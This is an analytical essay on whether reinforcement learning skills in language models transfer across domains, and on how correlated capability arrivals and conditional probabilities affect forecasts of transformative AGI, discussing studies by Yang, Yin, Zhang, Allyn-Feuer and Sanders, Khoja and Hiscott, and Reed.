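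Other studies disagree about which skills transfer best. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests transfer among four domains, using a guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of the measured score. Training on one domain raised this minimum on another in nine of the 12 possible pairings. Maths helped all three other domains, while training on SQL, a language for querying databases, made maths worse. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks maths among the least transferable of six domains. It proposes using the model's gradients to estimate how much each domain helps the others, then training more on the helpful ones. This method beat random domain selection in all six domains. The usefulness of maths may depend on which other domains a study includes.

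Skills that involve similar actions tend to help each other more. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained in six social settings. The largest gains were between two price negotiations. Training on the first raised the score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on calendar scheduling lowered performance in both a price negotiation and a job interview. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) examines five other domains and finds that reasoning-heavy domains tend to reinforce each other, while following instructions and acting as an agent remain largely separate. The changes to the model's weights show the same pattern as its scores.

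### Learning something new or bringing out an existing skill?

A gain on an untrained task doesn't prove that the model learned something new that helps with both tasks. The model may already have learned the skill for the untrained task during pretraining, and reinforcement learning may only have made the model use it more reliably.

Yang and colleagues found a pattern that suggests gains from reinforcement learning can carry over to untrained tasks. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then measured the change in its accuracy on all four, in percentage points.

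| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth improved scores on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, almost as much as maths practice did. But maths practice improved logic only a little. If the two skills depended on one newly learned ability, practising either should have improved both. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining included enough maths for any reinforcement learning to bring out the skill, but too few logic problems and puzzles for the same to happen with those. They didn't control the pretraining data, so this is a hypothesis.

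*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71.6% of MATH500 without further training. In the runs behind the table above, the same model started at 36–42% and reached only 66.3% after maths training. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, it started at 8–11%, although guessing would give about 25%. Yin and colleagues measured 43.4% on a subset of GPQA, also without further training. A model that can beat guessing but scores far below it is probably losing marks for a reason other than lack of ability, such as leaving answers unfinished or presenting them in the wrong form. Fixing such problems could account for much of the gain of about 20 points in maths.

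The way reinforcement learning adjusts a model makes this kind of gain likely. In GRPO, a method that several of these studies use, the model tries each problem several times. The method compares each attempt's reward R with the average for that problem:

advantage = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times, succeeds twice, and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.7 and each failure has an advantage of −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. It can improve at a problem only if it already solves it occasionally or trains on related problems.

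Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the training questions from that of the reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions each, drawn from competition maths, varied subjects on the web or open-ended chat. For maths and web questions, some copies received a reward for a correct final answer, and others received a score from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people would prefer, without access to the correct answer. Chat questions have no correct answer, so the copies trained on them received only the reward model's score. HumanEval tests programming, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses in open-ended conversation.

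| Questions | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Correct answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web | Correct answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training a model on chat questions, without feedback on whether its answers were correct, improved its maths and programming about as much as training it on maths did. Most of the benefit came quickly, with 1,000 chat questions raising accuracy to 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. Maths training kept a clear lead only on the hardest competition problems, where it scored 14.3% compared with 11.7% for chat training.

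If a skill improves by a similar amount after such different kinds of training, the model probably already had it to some degree. Results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, also support this. It scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training, well below the smaller model's 58.5%, but between 84.8% and 90.2% afterwards, so its starting score evidently understated its ability.

But the gains went beyond better-formatted answers. Yin and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, only 1.8% of the model's answers on MATH500 had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6% after training. Reinforcement learning might have reduced these errors by making the model more careful, for example, without teaching it any new mathematics.

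Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to try to distinguish new abilities from more reliable old ones. A model that solves a problem on 3% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 98% of the time. Training that raises its success rate to 60% therefore greatly increases pass@1 but barely changes pass@128. If pass@128 also rises substantially, the model is solving problems that it previously rarely solved even in 128 attempts.

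According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), some researchers find no such rise in maths and code and conclude that the original model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, while others find large rises on artificial tasks that pretraining barely covered. To reconcile these results, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments in which they controlled every stage of training.

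The researchers generated arithmetic word problems about animals in zoos and pretrained small models, with 100 million parameters, on problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems from one difficulty range at a time. An answer counted as correct only if both the steps and the result were right.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems like those in pretraining. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend an ability beyond what pretraining taught if the training problems are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

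Another of their experiments used the same arithmetic in problems about schools instead of zoos. Half of the reinforcement learning problems were about schools. When school problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to master them despite this practice. When they made up 1%, even in the simplest form with just two operations, the model went on to solve school problems with up to 20 operations. A small amount of earlier exposure thus let it build on the arithmetic it already knew.

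Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns to predict text from a narrower range of problems. With the same total computation, models given mid-training and then reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models given reinforcement learning alone. A developer who saw only the last stage might credit it with gains that depended on carefully chosen earlier data. The experiment used only one artificial type of problem, so its results, especially the 1% figure, may not apply to ordinary language models.

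Reinforcement learning can still save a developer money when it brings out skills a model already has. One course of training might make the model more reliable at maths, programming and science, so that each needs less separate practice. But the developer has already paid for those skills in pretraining, and the saving doesn't extend to skills that pretraining barely covered. This is why maths practice could leave a model at 30% on logic puzzles, while practice on the puzzles took it to 98%.

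### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments train models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on a few thousand or tens of thousands of problems from a handful of domains. The leading companies' most capable models are much larger and train in many more environments. This could increase transfer, since reinforcement learning has more to bring out in a model that learned more in pretraining. Interference between languages also shrinks as models grow. But Hu and colleagues found that as models got larger, gains within the training domain grew more than gains outside it, although they could compare only a few model families.

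The number of training domains matters more for the dispute between Amodei and Patel. If GPT-1 is the right comparison, a model trained only on maths should generalise badly, so poor transfer after narrow training doesn't refute Amodei. A useful test has to vary the number of training domains and measure performance on tasks left out of training.

The pairs of training domains tested by Li and colleagues are a very small version of this test. For puzzles and maths, training on the other two domains helped more than training on either alone. Puzzle scores were 25.3% after training on both maths and code, compared with 22.4% for maths alone and 22.6% for code alone. Maths scores were 32.1% after training on both puzzles and code, compared with 29.5% and 19.2% for each alone. But code scores were 44.9% after training on both maths and puzzles, far below the 64.2% and 71.4% for each alone. The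 first two results fit Amodei's prediction and the third contradicts it, though the answer-format problems described above could affect all three.

Work on agents, which use tools over many steps, is closer to what the companies now do. In preliminary experiments, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents got worse in environments left out of training as they improved in the training environments. If the same happened in frontier systems, training on each new environment would add a skill but might weaken others. However, the experiments covered far fewer environments than a large company could build.

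A more decisive experiment would train copies of one large model in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same total computation for each copy, and test them all on tasks unlike any of those environments. If scores on the new tasks rose with the number of environments, each additional capability would be taking less training to acquire, as Amodei expects. If scores stayed flat, Patel's explanation for the environments would be more plausible. The experimenters would also have to test the original model on the new tasks with suitable instructions, or they might mistake an existing skill for a new one.

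Success across many jobs can't replace this experiment, because developers can combine skills they trained separately. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* describes training five specialist models, then having a single model learn from them all. The single model reaches the specialists' level with less data than they needed, but doesn't surpass them. It looks general, but the developer had to train each specialist first.

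The public case for broad transfer in frontier systems relies partly on statements from the companies that build them. In the interview with Patel, Amodei said that models already show "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but gave no figures. He is in a position to know, since Anthropic can see both what its models trained on and how they perform elsewhere, but the company also benefits if people believe him.

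Yin and colleagues partially tested this on a small scale. Training on maths with checkable answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, so some ability carried over to open-ended conversation, although part of the gain may come from the model learning to respond properly at all. Training on chat raised the score to 61.2. Another model of the same size scored only 30.3, despite training on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers as the maths-trained model. This resembles the way Amodei says his forecast could fail, with many skills generalising from checkable tasks but not far enough to cover the rest.

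## What can be inferred about how hard a set of capabilities will be?

Models often use the same parts for different tasks, and training on one task sometimes helps with another, but this isn't enough to judge how hard a whole set of capabilities will be to acquire. Sharing a part saves only the effort of building it again for each capability, which may be very little, and the rest of the set may be hard for other reasons.

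### From a shared part to an easy list

The components that two capabilities share may take little of the training. Suppose a model has to book flights and diagnose engine faults from their sound. Both tasks involve reading a request and writing a reply, so the model uses many of the same components for both. If reading and replying take 1 unit of training and each task takes 9 more, learning both takes 19 units instead of 20. A researcher who counted components might find a large overlap, but adding the two difficulties would overestimate the total by only about 5%.

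Difficulty also depends on whether developers have already done the shared work. In the earlier example, capabilities A, B and C together took 16 units of work, 7 of them shared. A developer whose model already has the shared part needs only the other 9, which are split among three separate jobs. The remaining work is then the sum of the three, and a forecaster who took off a further discount for sharing would count the same saving twice.

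The opposite mistake is to assume that the next capability will be easy to add because the last few were. Perhaps the last three took 3 units each because pretraining had already covered the common part. The next one might need a different common part that nobody has built, such as control of a robot's hands, and take 10 units or 100.

Even a large saving may not make the whole set ready sooner. Suppose a home-care robot needs nine conversation and planning skills, and also has to lift a frail person safely. The nine skills share most of their parts, which cuts the time to learn them from three years to one. If learning to lift takes eight years of physical trials, and developers work on everything at once, the robot is ready after eight years either way.

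A shared part can also be a shared bottleneck. Managing a project, tutoring a pupil for a year and running a long experiment might all depend on remembering what happened weeks ago. If so, all three are out of reach while models lack that kind of memory. If the three obstacles were unrelated, developers might have overcome one or two by now. But once somebody solves the memory problem, models may gain all three capabilities at almost the same time.

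### Five capabilities and one date

Suppose that each of five capabilities has a 50% chance of arriving by some date. If their arrivals are independent, the probability that all five arrive by then is (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3.1%. If all five depend only on overcoming the same obstacle, the probability is 50%.

A simple model covers a case in between. Let each capability's delay, counted from the date in question, be the sum of two random numbers:

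delay_i = C + E_i

C is the same for all five capabilities, perhaps because it depends on the supply of chips. E_i affects only capability i. C and the five E_i are independent draws from the same normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Half of the variance of each delay comes from C, so any two delays have a correlation of 0.5. Capability i arrives in time if its delay is below zero, that is, if E_i is less than −C.

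Because the bell curve is symmetric, −C can be treated as a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five E's, and each of the six is equally likely to be the largest. All five capabilities arrive in time exactly when −C is the largest, so the probability is 1/6, or 16.7%. For n capabilities it is 1/(n + 1). With ten, it is 1/11, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.1% if arrivals were independent, so ignoring the correlation understates the probability by a larger factor as the list grows.

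None of the five arrives in time when −C is the smallest of the six draws, which also has a probability of 1/6. Because −C is equally likely to take any of the six places in the order, every number of arrivals from zero to five has the same probability.

| Capabilities that arrive in time | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
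| 2 | 31.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Expected number | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The expected number stays at 2.5 because each capability still has a 50% chance. Correlation alone moves probability from the middle of the table to the ends without making any single capability easier. The chance that at least one of the five arrives falls from 96.9% to 83.3%, which should slightly reassure someone who fears any one of them.

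The 1/(n + 1) rule holds only when every capability has a 50% chance and the correlation is 0.5. Other values need a numerical calculation, but the pattern is similar.

Separately, a shared mechanism may reduce the training that each capability needs. Suppose this raises each capability's chance of arriving in time from 50% to 70%, and that arrivals stay independent. The chance that all five arrive in time is then 0.7^5 = 16.8%, almost the same as in the correlated case. But the expected number of arrivals rises to 3.5, and the chance that none arrives is only 0.2%. Two forecasters could therefore give the full set nearly the same probability and still disagree about whether sharing a mechanism makes any of the capabilities easier to acquire.

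Benchmark results can't supply the correlation needed to forecast when a set of capabilities will arrive. They show how scores vary among existing models, but a forecaster needs to know whether the same obstacles are delaying each capability. Scores on maths and contract law may rise together only because the company with the largest budget comes first in both. Whether each skill becomes reliable by 2030 may still depend on unrelated events, such as a better method for checking proofs and a decision by law firms to release their files. Conversely, if every current model scores zero on two skills, the scores show no correlation, yet the timing of both skills may depend on the same missing invention.

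### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

A forecaster can allow for dependence without choosing a correlation, by estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. In the model above, the first capability has a 1/2 chance of arriving in time. If it does, C was probably favourable, so the second has a chance of 2/3, the third 3/4, the fourth 4/5 and the fifth 5/6, each given that the earlier ones arrived in time. The product is 1/6, as before. Multiplying is valid whatever the dependence, as long as the forecaster raises each estimate by enough.

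In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They call AGI transformative if it can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. An expensive superhuman system would not qualify, nor would a cheap one with uneven abilities. They estimated the probability of each of ten conditions, assuming that the conditions above it in the table are met. The last column shows the product of the estimates up to and including that row.

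| Condition | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
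| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Critics are wrong to say that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat the conditions as independent. The estimates also depend on what each condition means. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043. Most wars would not cause such a delay, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can expect a fair amount of conflict and still give that figure.

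The first three conditions are harder to separate. The first requires algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. That seems to cover much of what the second and third require, so a world that meets the first should have a good chance of meeting the other two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have separate reasons for their low figures. Some skills need feedback from the physical world, which developers can't speed up by adding computers. Matching a human brain might also take an enormous amount of computing. They estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, with a wide range around that for what an early AGI would need.

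The serious objection is that estimates described as conditional can still be too low because they don't fully account for how the conditions depend on each other. Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and better control of robots all seem to result from the same progress. An expensive AGI could also help design chips and improve software, which would make the later conditions more likely.

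Timing shows how easily a forecaster can underestimate the effect. Suppose that good algorithms will arrive before 2043 and are equally likely to come early or late. If they come early, low running costs and plentiful robots each have an 80% chance. If they come late, each has a 10% chance. The two are otherwise unrelated. Each has a 45% chance overall, so a forecaster who multiplies the two gets about a 20% chance of both. The correct figure is about 32%, because if running costs do fall in time, the algorithms probably came early, which raises the chance of plentiful robots to 72%.

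Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. Suppose a player wins by rolling a total of at least 8 with two dice. Requiring at least 4 on each die gives a chance of 25%, but the true chance is 42%, because a 6 and a 2 also win. Likewise, very efficient algorithms might make a massive expansion of chip production unnecessary. The product of the ten estimates is the chance that all ten conditions hold, so the probability of transformative AGI is higher if it could arrive with one of them unmet.

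The list also includes five kinds of event that could delay AGI but none that could hasten it, such as a race between governments, an investment boom, or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AGI. If each of these three had a 5% chance of bringing about AGI by the date when it would otherwise arrive too late, the final estimate would be about 14% instead of 0.4%. A 5% chance may be far too high, since AGI might otherwise arrive decades late, but even at 1% each the estimate would be about 3%.

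Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated much of this. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they warn against neglecting alternative routes and against estimates that aren't conditional enough. On alternative routes, they reply that their conditions don't assume any particular algorithm or timetable. To make their estimates conditional, they substantially raised the one for production, because they expect a world on track for transformative AGI to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's. They lowered some estimates because they think such a world would also face greater risks from regulation, war and engineered pandemics.

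Their reply shows that they considered dependence, but not that they allowed enough for it. They invite readers to substitute their own numbers and predict that few will get above 10%. If a reader keeps the 60% for algorithms and all five estimates about derailment, but raises the four in between to 80%, 60%, 80% and 80%, the total becomes 7%, about 17 times the published 0.4%. Those four changes express one belief, that good algorithms would make most of the other technical problems much easier. The published figure is therefore a poor guide for anyone unsure about that belief, although it does show how demanding a standard "nearly all valuable tasks at human cost" is.

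### Uneven profiles

We can check how evenly abilities have advanced by looking at existing models. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a definition of AGI that Khoja had recently published with a large group of colleagues. The definition requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, maths, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

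OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The main improvements were in maths, image and sound processing, and the amount of text the model can consider at once. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage.

If one underlying ability raised every score, a model that had doubled its total would be unlikely to remain at zero on one of the ten. But this score is zero because developers freeze a model's weights after training, which prevents even a capable model from retaining what it learns during use. Khoja and Hiscott note that a model can appear to remember a long conversation by holding it in working memory, but that this isn't practical over weeks or months. The zero is good evidence that progress on other abilities doesn't supply a missing part of the design, but much weaker evidence about whether maths and reading share a mechanism.

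How the scores are combined also affects how close GPT-5 appears to be. Its average score is 57%. Khoja and Hiscott argue that a system may be only as strong as its weakest ability, and by that measure GPT-5 scores zero. The average suits a user with many unrelated tasks who can give the model the ones it does well, while the minimum suits a job that needs every ability, such as supervising a project for several months.

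Khoja gives a 50% probability that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% probability that one will by the end of 2030. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, so a model must earn more than five points on its weakest ability to score above 95%, even if it is perfect on the other nine. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except the one in long-term storage, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. If they are right about the other nine abilities, the forecast depends mostly on when developers solve long-term storage.

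Several of the other low scores may share a cause. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the problems as written descriptions instead of pictures. Models also did much worse on puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark when the puzzles were enlarged without changing their logic. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models' main weakness is perception, and that they reason well enough once they have the information. Developers would still have to work on perception, but because it is shared, improving it could raise the scores for visual processing, reasoning and working memory together.

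Visual abilities have not all improved at the same rate, however. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o, a 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and people scored 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, accuracy rose from 38.8% with GPT-4o to 59.7% with GPT-5. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models were still only slightly better than chance. A single score for "visual processing" doesn't show these differences, so even the ten-part profile may be too coarse for a forecaster whose list includes handling physical objects.

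### Would automated AI research supply the rest?

AI research is unusual among capabilities because a system that could do it might then develop the others, even if they share no mechanism with it. For example, an automated researcher that negotiates badly could still design training that makes another model good at negotiating.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this would not quickly lead to superintelligence in every field. It responds to forecasts such as *AI 2027*, which, according to Reed, predicts systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task within a year of the full automation of coding.

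He thinks models progress by training on particular tasks rather than through a general intelligence that rises with each release. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer typically spends a week correcting one observed failure in a leading model. He expects this piecemeal work to continue because he has seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning generalises broadly. The experiments on small open models gave mixed results on that question.

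Reed then argues that most tasks have left no suitable training data. Programming is an exception, because a program is both the work and a record of it. The internet contains plenty of advice on raising investment or negotiating with an armed group, but hardly any records of the steps people took. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. For example, he says Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game *Dominion* but isn't very good at playing it.

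Reed argues that a more efficient learner, which gets more out of each example, still can't learn when there are no examples. He also doubts that simulations can supply them. Automated researchers with no access to real results would have to rely on their own tests, and good test scores can mislead. Reed reports that on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

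Some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them, and their choices may depend on what competitors do next. Reed associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek, and concludes that even a highly intelligent simulator couldn't generate the missing data. He therefore expects that an isolated data centre would improve its test scores without becoming equally capable in the outside world. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed still thinks superintelligence is possible, but that it would need slow and expensive deployment across the economy.

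Learning theory supports part of this argument. The bound from Tripuraneni and colleagues implies that a new task needs some examples of its own, however good the shared representation is.

The best reply to Reed is that a model needs real examples but might not need many. A new employee can learn a firm's habits from a few dozen corrected attempts, without a record of everyone who has ever done the job. If automated researchers found a method that let models learn as efficiently, a short trial in each industry might provide enough data, and the need for deployment would then delay progress by months instead of decades. Reed shows that models can't always do without real examples, but the number they need could still be small.

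Reed doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could judge which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on. But they could hold back unfamiliar programming languages, games and scientific datasets, and measure how quickly each method learned them. It is uncertain whether success on those would carry over to running a restaurant, for the same reason that transfer from maths to other work is uncertain.

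Automation could also make piecemeal training much faster. If each of 10,000 failures takes an engineer a week to correct, 100 engineers would need about two years. 1,000 automated engineers working at the same speed would need ten weeks. Automation would reduce the human effort even if no skill helped with any other, provided the automated engineers could check the results. Reed accepts that AI companies can be their own customers for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, so the speed-up should reach those fields first.

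A reader commenting on Reed's essay adds that companies could start with industries where deployment is easy, such as subscription software, and that a model's ability to generalise might improve suddenly once it has enough data. Small networks sometimes show such a jump, known as grokking, but the commenter acknowledges that nobody knows where the threshold would be for this kind of learning.

These replies are strongest for work that produces quick, inexpensive feedback. An automated researcher could try thousands of changes to a program in a day. It could propose thousands of treatments for Alzheimer's disease, but it would have to wait to see whether patients' memories declined more slowly.
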